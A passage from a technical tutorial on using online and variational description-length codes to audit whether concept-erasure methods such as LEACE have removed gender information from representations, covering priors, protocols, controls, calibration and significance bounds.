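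Under one of the priors in Louizos and colleagues' layers, switching an input off adds zero bits to the codelength, but only by convention. This prior is log-uniform, meaning that it spreads probability evenly over the logarithm of a scale's size. It is also improper, meaning that its total probability is infinite, so no real code corresponds to it. *Variational Dropout Sparsifies Deep Neural Networks* (2017) explains that the KL divergence is therefore defined only up to an additive constant, which it sets so that pure noise adds zero bits.

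Hron, Matthews and Ghahramani (2018), in *Variational Bayesian dropout*, conclude that the usual description-length argument cannot explain the sparsity that this prior produces. Cutting the prior off at a smallest and largest value makes it proper, but they show that the results then depend on the cut-offs. With the range of ordinary 32-bit numbers, for example, each switched-off scale would add roughly 5.5 bits to the codelength. For 768 inputs, that is about 4,200 bits, a seventh of the prior code for the biographies. This constant cancels when an auditor subtracts the codelength before erasure from the one after, provided the probe and prior are the same, but it still affects the saving over the prior code.

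Voita and Titov do not state which of Louizos and colleagues' priors they used. The alternative, the horseshoe prior, is a proper distribution and does not have this problem.

### When a failed fit looks like erasure

A variational probe can also return to the prior while the vectors still reveal gender. *Structured Bayesian Pruning via Log-Normal Multiplicative Noise* (2017) describes an extreme case. If the scales have a log-uniform prior and β uses log-normal distributions, the best solution is always to make the noise infinite. Because of the prior alone, the network then learns nothing from the data, however informative they are, and an auditor using this setup would conclude that every eraser succeeded.

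A proper prior can also hide information if it is too narrow. Suppose an eraser has shrunk the gender signal without removing it, so that a probe needs a large weight to use what is left. A weight with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.05 takes 4.3 bits to encode when the prior's standard deviation σ₀ is 1, but 289 bits when σ₀ is 0.05. A σ₀ of 0.05 worked best for the image networks in *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models*, but with that prior the shortest code may not use a weak signal.

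Auditors can avoid some of this by trying several widths and keeping the shortest code, since announcing the choice takes only a few bits, as with other settings. *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (2025) describes adaptive priors, where Alice first sends the prior's settings and includes those bits in the codelength.

Poor optimisation is harder to rule out. In the coreference example, the gap in accuracy between the variational and the ordinary probe revealed the problem, so it is worth training both on the erased vectors. Initialising the variational probe with the weights of a trained ordinary probe may also help. Louizos and colleagues found that this improved accuracy by one or two points on a large image network. If the ordinary probe beats the majority-class rate on new data and the variational code still equals the prior code, the vectors contain information that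 the code does not capture.

### Choosing between the codes

The online code is easier to set up because it uses an ordinary probe and loss, although the auditor has to train the probe several times. The variational code needs only one training run, but it requires new layers, a prior and a longer search for good settings.

Ray Choudhury and Kalra doubt that large datasets need either the online or the variational code. Under their rule, a simple probe's weights take the same number of bits whichever vectors it is trained on, so only the log loss can differ between two representations. This argument is reasonable for linear probes. For Voita and Titov's two-layer probe, however, the rule would give about 20 million bits for the weights alone, while the entire variational code for the real tags at layer 0 took 163,000 bits. The number of bits needed for the weights of such a probe depends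 heavily on what it has to learn.

The variational code was slightly more stable than the online code across Voita and Titov's ten probe settings. At layer 0, its codelength for the random tags ranged from 254,000 to 336,000 bits, while the online codelength ranged from 275,000 to 438,000. The variational code also has no block schedule, which can help with small datasets. On a relation-classification task with 6,851 training examples, the labels at layer 0 took 11,500 bits with the variational code and 15,900 with the online code.

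Voita and Titov recommend the variational code to researchers who want to inspect the pruned probe, and the online code to those who want simplicity. The online code is the better main measurement for an erasure audit because it does not depend on a weight prior that can make a failed fit look like a successful erasure. The variational code is most useful as a second measurement, especially when the auditor wants to know how large a network it takes to extract the remaining information.

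## Setting up the comparison before and after erasure

An auditor tests an eraser by computing the online codelength of the same concept labels twice, once from the original representations and once from the erased ones. The difference between the two codelengths reflects the erasure only if the runs match in everything else and the eraser was fitted without the labels being encoded.

### The protocol

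1. Split the labelled examples at random into three parts: a large one to fit the eraser, a small one for development, and one to code.
2. Fit the eraser on the first part, using its concept labels. Then freeze it and apply it to the other two parts.
3. Rescale the original and erased vectors by the same rule.
4. Fix the order of the coding examples, the cuts between blocks, the probe family, the random seeds and the list of probe settings to try.
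5. Compute the codelength of the coding labels from the original vectors, and then from the erased ones.
6. Repeat the computation with shuffled labels and with a random projection, as controls.

The version of Bias in Bios that Saillenfest and Lemberger used is already split into 65%, 10% and 25%. An auditor could fit the eraser on the first 260,000 biographies, keep 40,000 for development and code the gender labels of the remaining 100,000. When Belrose and colleagues erased parts of speech from language models, they similarly fitted LEACE on about 4.2 million tokens (words or pieces of words) and measured its effect on another 4.2 million.

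In step 2, the eraser has to transform each coding vector without access to its label. Some erasers need the label of every example they transform and can write information about that label into the vector.

The development part, which the probes' stopping rule uses, has to be separate from the fitting part. No linear probe can beat a constant guess on the data used to fit LEACE, so a stopping rule that used this data would favour probes that had learned almost nothing. The auditor would then miss any gender information left in the coding part.

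Equal tuning effort means trying the same list of settings on both versions, because a learning rate that works well for the original vectors may work poorly for the erased ones. For their additional probe families, Simai and colleagues report three random restarts for a four-layer network, seven settings for a support vector machine and two for a nearest-neighbour classifier. With eight settings, specifying the best one adds 3 bits to the codelength, which can matter when the erased vectors save only a few bits.

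### How much harder to learn, and how much is left

The auditor can make two comparisons with the codelength after erasure:

rise = L_erased − L_original

saving = L_prior − L_erased

The rise in codelength measures how much harder the concept has become for this probe family to learn, while the saving measures what the probe can still use. In the worked example with 1,600 biographies, the online code took 460 bits before erasure. Suppose that after erasure the probes' losses on the last four blocks are 1.10, 1.04, 1.00 and 0.97 bits per label.

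| Block | Labels sent | Loss, original | Cost, original (bits) | Loss, erased | Cost, erased (bits) | Cost, prior code (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1–100 | 1.00 | 100 | 1.00 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 101–200 | 0.60 | 60 | 1.10 | 110 | 100 |
| 3 | 201–400 | 0.40 | 80 | 1.04 | 208 | 200 |
| 4 | 401–800 | 0.25 | 100 | 1.00 | 400 | 400 |
| 5 | 801–1,600 | 0.15 | 120 | 0.97 | 776 | 800 |
| Total | | | 460 | | 1,594 | 1,600 |

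Erasure raises the codelength by 1,134 bits, which cuts the saving over the prior code from 1,140 bits to 6. The last block alone saves 24 bits. Its loss of 0.97 bits per label is what a probe would achieve if it gave its guess a probability of 0.6 and was right 60% of the time. The total saving is smaller because the probes trained on 100 and 200 labels overfitted and wasted 18 bits. Taken alone, the total would suggest that the eraser had removed nearly everything, and it would be only modest evidence that anything remains.

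A large rise does not show that the eraser has removed the concept. If the erased code had taken 1,000 bits, the codelength would have more than doubled, rising by 540 bits, but the saving would still be 600 bits. Conversely, if the original vectors contained hardly any gender information, even a perfect eraser would raise the codelength by only a few bits.

*Slowing Learning by Erasing Simple Features* (Quirke and Belrose, 2025) used the rise to study how erasure affects learning. Quirke and Belrose erased class information from images, then trained networks to classify them. On CIFAR10 images with normalised pixels, LEACE lengthened the online code by 2% to 19%, depending on the type of network. They conclude that LEACE reliably makes features harder to learn. The networks could still learn the classes from nonlinear patterns, so the result doesn't mean that the class information was gone.

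### Shuffled labels, random projections and a common scale

For the shuffled-label control, the auditor randomly reassigns the coding labels among the coding examples and computes the codelength again from the same vectors. The number of women and men stays the same, so the length of the prior code does too. The vectors and labels no longer have any real relationship to learn, so any bits beyond the prior code come from overfitting and from the uniform code on the first block.

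Suppose the shuffled labels in the example take 1,658 bits. Overfitting then adds 58 bits even when the vectors contain no information about the labels, and the code for the real labels is 64 bits shorter than the code for the shuffled labels. The codelength varies between shuffles, so the auditor should run several. Unlike the random tags in Voita and Titov's control task, shuffled labels do not repeat in a way that a probe could memorise.

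The random projection tests whether the rise in codelength comes from removing the concept or just from removing dimensions. The auditor deletes random directions from the original vectors, as many as the eraser deleted, so that both versions have the same rank (the number of independent directions in which the vectors vary). For a two-valued concept, LEACE deletes only one of 768 directions, and deleting a random one should hardly matter. The control matters more for the strongest version of Saillenfest and Lemberger's eraser, which keeps only 50 of the 768. Keeping 50 random directions may also make gender harder to learn, and only the rise beyond that is specific to the eraser.

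Researchers already use this control when they erase a property from a language model to see whether its predictions get worse. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) uses it to compare three erasers. One of them, INLP (iterative nullspace projection), repeatedly trains a linear classifier and deletes the directions it uses. In two out of three cases, random projections harmed the model's main task more than INLP did, so the harm from INLP could not be attributed to the missing property. This never happened with LEACE or with mean projection, a similar method that removes the difference between class means. The difference is partly explained by how many dimensions each method deletes. When Belrose and colleagues erased parts of speech from BERT, INLP removed 360 dimensions in 20 rounds, while LEACE removed 17.

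An eraser that replaced every vector with zeros would pass any test of concept removal, so it is also worth computing the codelength of the occupation labels to check that the eraser has kept the useful information.

Scale matters because probes learn at different speeds from large and small numbers. If an eraser divided every number by ten, a linear probe would need weights ten times as large to make the same predictions. With the same learning rate, the probe would take longer to reach those weights, and the codelength would rise even though the eraser had removed no information.

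A simple remedy is to centre each version and divide all its numbers by one constant, chosen so that the average variance per dimension is 1. Dividing each dimension by its own standard deviation is riskier after erasure, because a dimension that has lost nearly all its variance may contain only rounding errors, which the division would magnify. The auditor can calculate each version's mean and scaling constant from the coding vectors, since Bob already has the vectors and the calculation uses no labels.

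Quirke and Belrose's results suggest that the scale of the inputs can affect how erasers compare. Their ALF-QLEACE method applies LEACE and then deletes the directions in which the classes differ most in variance. It removes more than LEACE but usually lengthened the code less. Quirke and Belrose suspected that deleting the directions with the highest variance had made the data easier to learn from, so they tried normalising every pixel to zero mean and unit variance. ALF-QLEACE then gave a longer code than LEACE for two simple types of network, but still gave a shorter one for two modern types. They call the outcome ambiguous.

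### Why the eraser must not see the coded labels

Fitting the eraser on the coding examples systematically biases the predictions of a probe trained on the earlier examples against the correct labels of the later ones.

Suppose an auditor fits LEACE on all 1,600 biographies and then codes their labels. Across the whole sample, the women's mean vector now equals the overall mean m. At some cut, Alice has sent the labels of a women and has b women still to send. The women's overall mean is the weighted average of the means of these two groups:

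a · m_sent + b · m_rest = (a + b) · m.

Rearranging gives

m_rest − m = −(a/b)(m_sent − m).

If the women already sent lie on one side of the overall mean, the remaining women must lie on the other side. The same holds for men. Write D for the women's mean minus the men's mean. If the ratio a/b is the same for both genders, subtracting one equation from the other gives

D_rest = −(a/b) · D_sent.

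For example, suppose each biography is represented by a single number, and that by chance the women among the first 800 average 0.1 higher than the men. The women among the last 800 must then average 0.1 lower than the men. A probe trained on the first half learns that higher numbers suggest a woman, but in the second half they suggest a man.

The reversal grows during transmission. At the four cuts in the example, a/b is about 0.07, 0.14, 0.33 and 1, so the reversal is strongest in the last block, which contains half of the labels.

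The chance difference between the means is tiny in one dimension, but these differences add up over many dimensions. Suppose each vector has 768 independent numbers with unit variance and contains no gender information. At the last cut, the difference in each number has a standard deviation of √(4/800 − 4/1,600) = 0.05, so D_sent is about 0.05 × √768 ≈ 1.4 long. Along that direction, the women and men in the last block are 1.4 standard deviations apart, in the wrong order. A simple linear probe that assigns each vector to the nearer class mean would be right only about 24% of the time.

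This inflates the codelength. If the probe gives each guess a probability of 0.6, the last block takes 945 bits. It would take 824 bits if the probe were right half the time, as expected when there is nothing to learn. The extra 121 bits would make the eraser look better than it is and could hide a real saving in codelength.

The auditor has also broken the rules of the code, since Bob is supposed to have only the representations and their values now depend on labels that Alice has not sent. If Bob knew how the auditor had fitted the eraser, he could reverse every prediction and be right about 76% of the time.

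Neuroscientists have run into the same problem. Snoek, Miletić and Scholte (2018), in *How to control for confounds in decoding analyses of neuroimaging data*, predicted gender from brain scans after removing the linear effect of brain size from every feature. When they removed it from the whole sample before splitting the data into training and test sets, accuracy fell significantly below chance in many of their analyses. In simulated data that contained no information about the target, accuracy fell as the correlation between the removed variable and the target grew stronger. When the two were identical, which amounts to linear erasure of the label itself, a classifier with 1,000 features got every test example wrong.

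*Distributional bias compromises leave-one-out cross-validation* (Austin, Pe'er and Korem, 2024) reports a related effect in the labels. Leave-one-out cross-validation holds out one example at a time. Holding out a woman makes women slightly rarer in the training data, so a model that favours the more common class is biased towards the wrong label for her. On random data, logistic regression scored 0.23 on a ranking measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A rule that ignored the features and returned the negative of the average training label scored 1.

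Snoek and colleagues solved their problem by fitting the correction on the training data alone, separately for each split, which brought accuracy on the simulated data back to chance. An online code could do the same by refitting the eraser at each cut on the examples whose labels have already been sent. But the probe would then train on the same examples as the eraser, and LEACE makes the class means equal on those examples. A linear probe would learn nothing from them, even if the eraser left gender information in new biographies. If the eraser is fitted on a separate part of the data, both the probe's training data and the labels it predicts are new to the eraser.

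Published audits do not always make this separation. Saillenfest and Lemberger calculated codelengths on the full training set of 10,777 word vectors, which they had also used to fit their eraser. Their codelengths reached 34,100 bits, although the uniform code for three classes takes only about 17,100. The reversal and ordinary overfitting may each account for some of the excess. The shuffled-label control can help distinguish them, because overfitting lengthens the code for both real and shuffled labels, whereas the reversal affects only the real labels. If the real labels consistently take more bits than shuffled ones, the auditor should check whether they were used to fit the eraser.

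### What to report

A codelength is hard to interpret without the number of labels and classes. In their main results for Bias in Bios, Saillenfest and Lemberger report a codelength of 193,500 bits after their strongest erasure. According to their supplement, they used 100,000 biographies, so the uniform code would take 100,000 bits, at one bit per label, and the reported code is almost twice as long. Without the loss on each block, readers cannot tell whether the extra bits come from a few early probes or from all of them.

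For the worked example, a full report would look like this:

| | Original | Erased |
|---|---|---|
| Labels coded (n) | 1,600 | 1,600 |
| Classes (K) | 2 | 2 |
| Prior code (bits) | 1,600 | 1,600 |
| Online codelength (bits) | 460 | 1,594 |
| Bits per label | 0.288 | 0.996 |
| Saving over the prior code (bits) | 1,140 | 6 |
| Compression relative to the uniform code | 3.48 | 1.004 |
| Loss on blocks 2 to 5 (bits per label) | 0.60, 0.40, 0.25, 0.15 | 1.10, 1.04, 1.00, 0.97 |

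The controls belong in the same table, along with the spread over several random seeds. Voita and Titov used five seeds and found that the ranking of two of ELMo's layers changed from seed to seed when they compared accuracy, but not when they compared codelength.

The report should also give the base of the logarithm. With natural logarithms, the 1,594 bits become 1,105 nats, and a reader who mistook the nats for bits would see a saving of 495 bits instead of 6.

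## When codelength reveals what near-chance accuracy hides, and when it does not

Codelength depends on how much probability the probe gives each label, while accuracy depends only on which class the probe ranks first. Codelength also includes the bits needed to learn the probe from the labels, whereas accuracy measures only the trained probe's predictions. Because codelength scores probabilities, it can reveal information when accuracy is near chance. But the bits needed to learn the probe can obscure information that would show up in accuracy.

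Each constructed example below has 10,000 labels. To separate the two effects, the calculations start with a probe that already assigns the true probabilities, then add the extra codelength from having to learn them.

### A rare concept

Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 people belong to a minority group, and one feature still carries information about membership after erasure. It splits the people into two halves, and members make up 5% of one half and 15% of the other.

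The best guess for everyone is still "not a member". That guess is right for 95% of one half and 85% of the other, so accuracy is 90%, the same as the majority-class rate. A larger test set would not help, because there is no accuracy above that rate to detect.

The labels still take fewer bits. Write h(p) for the entropy of a label whose two values have probabilities p and 1 − p. Then

prior code: 10,000 × h(0.10) = 4,690 bits

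code using the feature: 5,000 × h(0.05) + 5,000 × h(0.15) = 1,432 + 3,049 = 4,481 bits.

The saving is 209 bits, and it arises because entropy is a curve, whereas the accuracy of the best guess, max(p, 1 − p), is a straight line on either side of p = 0.5. If two groups both start at 10% and move to 5% and 15%, their average accuracy stays the same but their average entropy falls. Accuracy rises only if the feature pushes some group past 50%.

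Accuracy can hide much more information than this. Suppose the feature instead ruled out 8,000 people completely and left all 1,000 members among the other 2,000. Accuracy would still be 90%, but the code would shrink to 2,000 bits, a saving of 2,690 bits.

Balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on members and non-members, would reveal the feature too. Guessing "member" for everyone in the 15% half correctly classifies 75% of members and 53% of non-members, for a balanced accuracy of 64% against a chance level of 50%. Hu and Xing (2013) make a similar point about medical diagnosis in *A New Approach of Deriving Bounds between Entropy and Error*. A single error rate is a poor guide when one class is rare, because it does not distinguish missed illnesses from false alarms.

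Learning the two rates from the labels adds little to the codelength. Alice and Bob can keep a running count of members in each half. *Minimum Description Length Revisited* (Grünwald and Roos, 2019) recommends smoothing such counts. After m labels in a half, m₁ of them members, the next person's estimated probability of membership is (m₁ + ½)/(m + 1). Without smoothing, the estimate would stay at zero until the first member appeared, and that member's label would take infinitely many bits. With smoothing, each rate adds about ½ log₂ 5,000 ≈ 6 bits, so about 197 of the 209 bits remain.

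### Several ways to be right 52% of the time

Suppose the concept is gender, the data has 5,000 women and 5,000 men, and the best possible probe is right 52% of the time. The prior code takes 10,000 bits. The probe's code is shorter by an amount that depends on how the eraser has distributed the remaining information.

In one case, 4% of 10,000 vectors reveal their label with certainty and the rest reveal nothing about it. Accuracy is 0.04 × 100% + 0.96 × 50% = 52%. Encoding the labels takes no bits for the 400 revealing vectors and one bit each for the other 9,600, which saves 400 bits compared with using one bit for every label.

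In the other case, every vector carries the same faint signal, and the probe gives its guess a probability of 0.52 each time. Relative to one bit per label, a correct guess saves log₂(0.52/0.5) = 0.0566 bits and a wrong one loses log₂(0.5/0.48) = 0.0589 bits. Over 10,000 labels,

5,200 × 0.0566 − 4,800 × 0.0589 ≈ 294 − 283 ≈ 12 bits,

once the rounding is undone (the exact figure is 11.5).

Other arrangements fall in between:

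| Examples with a signal | Accuracy on those examples | Overall accuracy | Bits saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 100% | 52% | 400 |
| 1,000 | 70% | 52% | 119 |
| 2,000 | 60% | 52% | 58 |
| 10,000 | 52% | 52% | 12 |

For two classes, Hu and Xing give limits that go back to Robert Fano and V. A. Kovalevskij. If the best possible predictor has error rate e, the conditional entropy of the label lies between 2e and the binary entropy h(e). With e = 0.48, that is between 0.96 and 0.9988 bits per label. The prior code takes 1 bit per label, so any arrangement must save between 12 and 400 bits over 10,000 labels.

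The two erasers score the same on accuracy and balanced accuracy. The one with a saving of 400 bits has failed completely for 400 people in the dataset, while the one with a saving of 12 bits has left nobody's gender much easier to guess than before.

Codelength is still an average, so it does not identify the 400 people. In a toy model from *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, a rule that saves Δ bits on a share π of the examples improves the expected loss by only πΔ bits per example, which here is 0.04 × 1 = 0.04. An auditor can find the exposed people by looking for labels whose log loss is near zero, then checking that the same probe is not confidently wrong about others.

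### The cost of learning 768 weights

A real probe has to learn where the signal is. Under the rule that Ray Choudhury and Kalra apply to simple probes, this adds half of log₂ n bits per weight to the codelength. Grünwald and Kotłowski (2010), in *Prequential Plug-In Codes that Achieve Optimal Redundancy Rates*, call this rule the "k over 2 log n formula", where k is the number of weights.

The formula follows from adding up the losses due to imprecise weights. After i labels, the squared error in an estimated weight is proportional to 1/i. The extra log loss on the next label is proportional to that squared error, and for one weight it comes to about 1/(2i) nats. Summing over all n labels gives

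½ (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n) ≈ ½ ln n nats = ½ log₂ n bits.

For 10,000 labels, that is 6.64 bits per weight. Learning a linear probe on 768-dimensional vectors therefore takes about 768 × 6.64 ≈ 5,100 bits, excluding the constant term.

*From Human Corrections to Learned Segmentations* sets out the assumptions behind the rule:

- The number of weights stays fixed while the number of labels grows.
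- The examples are independent draws from the same distribution.
- Some setting of the weights gives the true probabilities.
- Those weights are not at the edge of the allowed range, and the data can determine each of them.
- The code is a suitable one, such as a Bayesian average over all possible weights. The rule does not cover every sequence of trained probes.

The rule also leaves out a constant for each weight. With 768 weights, these constants can add up to several hundred bits.

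Most of these assumptions fit an erasure audit poorly, starting with the number of weights. In *Logistic Regression Regret*, Shamir (2020) studied how many more bits an online learner needs than someone who knows the best weights from the start. Shamir showed that Bayesian methods achieve the half-log rate, up to a smaller term, when the number of weights grows more slowly than the cube root of the number of labels. For 10,000 labels, the cube root is about 22, far below 768 weights.

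Learning the probe can take fewer bits if the weights are known to be small. For features between −1 and 1 and a weight vector of length at most B, Shamir gives an upper bound of roughly (k/2) log₂(B²n/k) bits. With B = 1, this is about 1,400 bits for the linear probe. The 5,100 bits are thus a rough guide. A careful Bayesian code could need considerably fewer, while an unregularised probe could need many more because its early versions assign high probability to wrong labels.

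Erasure can also change the number of weights that count toward the codelength. *From Human Corrections to Learned Segmentations* notes that k is the number of dimensions the data can identify, which may be smaller than the number of parameters in the network. After Saillenfest and Lemberger's strongest erasure, which keeps 50 dimensions, a linear probe has 50 weights to determine, which adds about 330 bits to the code instead of 5,100. Such an eraser lengthens the code by removing gender information but also shortens it by leaving the probe less to learn.

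A probe of the wrong form can also change the extra codelength that comes from learning its parameters. For models with a single parameter, *Asymptotic Log-loss of Prequential Maximum Likelihood Codes* shows that this extra codelength is multiplied by the variance of the real data divided by the variance that the best-fitting model predicts. Grünwald and Kotłowski proved that no other way of estimating the parameter reliably avoids this, as long as each prediction comes from the model. They also found a small adjustment that restores the usual extra codelength by moving predictions slightly outside the model. The problem is probably minor for faint gender signals, because when every label is close to 50:50, its variance is close to 0.25 whether or not the model is right.

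### A faint signal that accuracy can find

In the 52% example, the faint signal would save a linear probe's online code about 12 bits, but learning the probe would add about 5,100 by the half-log rule. The total would be 10,000 − 12 + 5,100 ≈ 15,090 bits, about 50% longer than the prior code. Even with Shamir's lower figure of 1,400 bits for learning, the online code would be longer than the prior code, so the codelength would not reveal the signal.

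Accuracy only slightly above chance can still show that some information about the concept remains. If a trained probe predicts about 5,200 of 10,000 held-out labels correctly, it gets 200 more right than the 5,000 expected by chance. The standard error is √(10,000 × 0.25) = 50 labels, so the result is four standard errors above chance. Random guessing would do this well about once in 30,000 tests.

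This comparison assumes that we already have a probe that reaches 52%. Suppose each vector contains 768 numbers, all +1 or −1. One of them matches the person's gender 52% of the time, and the others are random. A simple linear probe could assign each vector to the nearer class mean. If trained on 10,000 labels, it would learn mostly noise and score about 50.2% on new data, which a test on 10,000 labels could not distinguish from chance. If trained on a million labels, it would score about 51.7%, more than three standard errors above chance on the same test.

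Accuracy therefore has the advantage only when the auditor has many more labels for training than the online code encodes, or already knows where to look. Accuracy includes no penalty for the million training labels, whereas an online code has to send every label used for training. With 10,000 labels for training and 10,000 for testing, neither measure would detect the signal with this probe.

A probe that used only the informative number would come close to the 12 bits available but still exceed them. It would need about 7 bits to learn its one weight, and Alice would need another log₂ 768 ≈ 10 bits to tell Bob which number to use.

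The same 5,100 bits would also outweigh the 209 bits from the rare concept and the 400 bits from the exposed subset. Codelength reveals those signals only if the probe family can learn them in few bits, for example by keeping counts for a few groups. Scoring probabilities makes a signal detectable in principle, but the online code gets shorter only when the signal saves more bits than learning it adds.

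### Held-out log loss

An auditor can score a probe's probabilities without counting the bits that learning adds to the codelength. The auditor trains the probe on one set of labeled examples, averages its log loss on another set, and compares this held-out log loss with the entropy of the class frequencies.

Held-out log loss is the height of the learning curve at one point, while the online codelength is the area under it, as Whitney, Song and colleagues point out in *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors* (2020).

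The rare-concept example shows how much this can matter. The calculation behind the half-log rule gives a linear probe trained on i labels an excess log loss of about 768/(2i) nats per label. With 100,000 separate training labels, that is 0.0055 bits per label, or about 55 bits over 10,000 test labels, so held-out log loss would show a saving of about 209 − 55 = 154 bits. The online code for the 10,000 labels would be thousands of bits longer than the prior code.

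Held-out log loss still includes some excess loss because the final probe's weights are imprecise. With only 10,000 training labels, the same probe would have an excess loss of about 550 bits over the test set, enough to hide the 209-bit signal. More training data reduces this excess, whereas the total excess from learning in an online code keeps growing.

Held-out log loss doesn't measure how hard the concept was to learn. Whitney and colleagues use an example in which each vector is a string of random bits, and the label is 1 if an odd number of the bits in certain secret positions are 1. If each vector has 768 bits, a probe that exactly solves the linear equations defined by the labels can predict the label of any new vector that is a combination of earlier ones. At most 768 vectors are not such combinations, and each of their labels takes one bit to encode. The online code for 10,000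 labels therefore takes about 768 bits, even though the final probe predicts new labels perfectly and has a held-out log loss of zero.

If the vector had contained the label itself, the held-out log loss would also have been zero, but the code would have taken only a few bits. Only the online code distinguishes a concept that can be read directly from the vector from one that a probe must learn from hundreds of examples. Held-out log loss is more relevant for an auditor who wants to know whether the concept is recoverable at all.

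The excess description length, which is the online codelength minus n times the held-out log loss, isolates the learning cost. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* argues that its expected value is zero for random labels, so a clearly positive value means there is something to learn. This does not hold for a probe that overfits early and recovers later. With random labels, the linear probe's online code would still contain thousands of bits of learning cost, while its final held-out loss would exceed chance by only about 550 bits over 10,000 labels. The excess description length would therefore be large and positive even with nothing to learn. The shuffled-label control reveals this because it would give a similar value.

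An auditor who has computed an online code already has one held-out log loss, namely the loss on the last block.

### Overconfident probes

The calculations for the 52% example assume that the probe is calibrated, meaning that its probabilities match how often it is right, and that it gives every guess a probability of 0.52. Many trained probes are overconfident and give their guesses too high a probability. Overconfidence lengthens the code but leaves accuracy unchanged, because the same class still gets the highest probability.

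The table shows the code for 10,000 balanced labels when the probe is right 52% of the time but states different levels of confidence.

| Stated confidence | Accuracy | Codelength (bits) | Saving over the prior code (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 52% | 52% | 9,988 | 12 |
| 54% | 52% | 10,000 | 0 |
| 60% | 52% | 10,177 | −177 |
| 70% | 52% | 11,013 | −1,013 |
| 90% | 52% | 16,736 | −6,736 |

An error of two percentage points in confidence is enough to cancel the saving. Overconfidence can also cancel the saving from a stronger signal. In the case where 400 examples reveal their label with certainty, suppose the probe predicts those perfectly but states 65% confidence on the other 9,600, where it is only guessing. Encoding those 9,600 labels then takes about 650 bits more than it would at 50% confidence, which turns a saving of 400 bits into a loss of about 250.

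Overconfidence is common, and it is not limited to large networks. In *Don't Just Blame Over-parametrization for Over-confidence*, Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021) cite an image classifier with an average confidence of 87% and an accuracy of 72%. They also prove that unregularised logistic regression on Gaussian inputs is overconfident at every confidence level above 50%, even when the model has the right form and there are many more training examples than weights. The gap between confidence and accuracy is roughly proportional to the number of weights divided by the number of training examples.

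The online code is especially prone to this problem because it uses probes trained on very little data. When a linear probe has more weights than training labels, it can usually separate the two classes perfectly. As Bai and colleagues explain, training then keeps increasing the weights, and the predicted probabilities approach 0 or 1. With 768-dimensional vectors, this can happen to every probe trained on fewer than 768 labels. Held-out log loss doesn't use those early probes, but it also rises if the final probe is overconfident.

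A representation can therefore contain a usable signal even when its codelength is well above the prior code's, and published audits of erased representations include codes longer than the uniform code. To test whether miscalibration is responsible, the auditor can use temperature scaling, which divides the probe's log-odds by a constant fitted on separate labels. This does not change which class the probe ranks first, so accuracy stays the same. For the probe in the table with 70% confidence, dividing the log-odds by about 10.6 lowers its confidence to 52% and restores the 12-bit saving.

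In an online code, Bob must be able to apply the same correction as Alice. At each cut, they can fit the constant on development labels they both hold, or on labels already sent but kept out of the probe's training. Fitting it on the probe's training labels would not work well, because an overfitted probe's confidence looks justified on those labels.

Regularisation, which penalises large weights during training, also reduces overconfidence. Bai and colleagues warn that the regularisation strength that gives the best accuracy may not give the best calibration. An auditor measuring codelength should choose the strength by log loss on the development labels, because choosing it by accuracy could leave the probe overconfident and the code longer than necessary.

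## What a saving proves and what its absence leaves open

In the worked example, the code for the erased vectors was 6 bits shorter than the prior code. Labels unrelated to the vectors will sometimes produce a saving this large by chance, so the auditor needs to know how often that happens.

### A bound on lucky savings

Suppose the labels are independent of the representations, and the auditor has fixed the code in advance: the probe family and its settings, the order of the examples, and the points where the data are cut into blocks. Let P(y) be the true probability of a whole sequence of labels y, and Q(y) the probability the code assigns to it. In the online code, Q(y) is the product of the probabilities successive probes assign to the labels. The saving relative to a code based on the true distribution is log₂(Q(y)/P(y)) bits.

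1. The average of the ratio Q/P under the true distribution is at most 1, because P cancels and the code's probabilities cannot add up to more than 1: E[Q/P] = Σ P(y) · Q(y)/P(y) = Σ Q(y) ≤ 1.
2. By Markov's inequality, a non-negative quantity with an average of at most 1 reaches the value c with probability at most 1/c. If it did so more often, those cases alone would push the average above 1.
3. A saving of k bits or more means that Q/P is at least 2ᵏ. Setting c = 2ᵏ gives

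Pr(saving ≥ k bits) ≤ 2⁻ᵏ.

Grünwald and Roos call this the "no-hypercompression inequality" and credit it to Grünwald's 2007 textbook. It is also known as Barron's inequality, after Andrew Barron, who stated it in his doctoral thesis.

For the 6-bit saving, the bound is 2⁻⁶, or 1 in 64. Counting sequences gives the same bound. If both genders are equally likely, all 2¹⁶⁰⁰ sequences of 1,600 labels have the same probability. A code that sends a sequence in 1,594 bits assigns it a probability of 2⁻¹⁵⁹⁴, and at most 2¹⁵⁹⁴ sequences, or 1 in 64, can be assigned a probability that high.

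The bound does not depend on the probe or the number of labels. A saving of 10 bits has a chance of at most 1 in 1,024 whether the auditor codes 1,600 labels or 100,000, so the total saving measures the strength of the evidence. Dividing that total by the number of labels gives the size of the leak per person, and the same 10 bits would point to a much smaller leak in the larger sample.

In the same example, the last block alone saved 24 bits, and the probability of saving that much by chance is at most 1 in 17 million. An auditor could use this bound if they had decided in advance to send the first four blocks with the prior code. If they picked the last block only after seeing the results for all four blocks that used a probe, they would have to subtract 2 bits from the saving, and the bound would be 1 in 4 million.

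Grünwald and Roos note that a researcher may look at a first result, decide to collect more data and add the two savings in codelength, which is not valid with ordinary p-values. If another 1,600 biographies saved 5 bits, the chance of saving 11 bits in total would be at most 1 in 2,048.

The auditor can also stop early. *A Sequential Nonparametric Two-Sample Test* (Lhéritier and Cazals, 2018) shows how to turn any sequential predictor into a test of whether two samples come from the same distribution. Women's and men's vectors have the same distribution exactly when gender and vector are independent, as *Advanced Tutorial* (2025) explains. The tutorial calls the resulting p-value "anytime-valid", meaning that the auditor can check it after every label and stop once it is low enough.

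Some codes do not allow early stopping. *Bayes, E-values, and Testing* (2026) accepts prequential codes as sequential evidence but rejects the normalised maximum likelihood code, a standard code in description length theory. That code's predictions depend on how many labels remain. In an example from Grünwald and Roos, it gives two zeros in a row a probability of 0.4 if the sequence ends there and 0.397 if a third digit follows.

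The bound also holds for the variational code if the auditor fixes a proper prior over the weights in advance, because the variational code is never shorter than the exact Bayesian code with the same prior, and the Bayesian code's probabilities add up to 1. The improper log-uniform prior doesn't define a real code, so the bound isn't guaranteed there.

### Why the observed frequencies are a cautious baseline

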